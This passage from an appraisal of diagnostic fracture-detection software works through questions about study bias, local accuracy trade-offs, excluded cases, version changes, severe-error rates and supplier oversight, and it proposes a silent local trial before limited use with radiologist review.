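5. **How did the researchers decide which X-rays showed a fracture?** They used a panel of two specialists who could see the software's marks. This may have made the software look better than it is.
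6. **Would the result hold for our mix of cases?** In the study, accuracy rose from 85% to 87%. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at the hospital, each 1,000 X-rays would bring 8 fewer missed fractures but 36 more false alarms, and accuracy would fall from 89% to 86.2%. The software would still be worth using if a false alarm were less than 22% as bad as a miss.
7. **Which cases are missing?** The software gave no result for 6% of the X-rays at the university hospitals, and the supplier left them out. The hospital should ask what they had in common.
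8. **Did the researchers test the version on sale?** They tested version 2, and the supplier now sells version 3. It should at least run the new version on the same X-rays and show where the outputs differ.
9. **How common could severe errors be?** The pilot is compatible with a rate of 1%, or 120 a year at this hospital.
10. **What happens after the sale?** The dossier does not explain who investigates errors, whether the supplier announces updates, or whether the hospital can refuse one.

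The reader study is promising enough to justify a local test, but the hospital should not rely on the software yet. It could run version 3 for two months without showing doctors the results. That would cover about 200 fractures, enough to measure the software's sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points. Its emergency doctors could then read a set of past X-rays with and without the software.

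If both results are good, the hospital could begin by using the model on X-rays of adults' wrists and ankles and have a radiologist check every X-ray the next morning. That check would find most missed fractures within a day. A child-welfare office has no such check on the families it decides not to investigate, so it should ask for stronger evidence before relying on a score.
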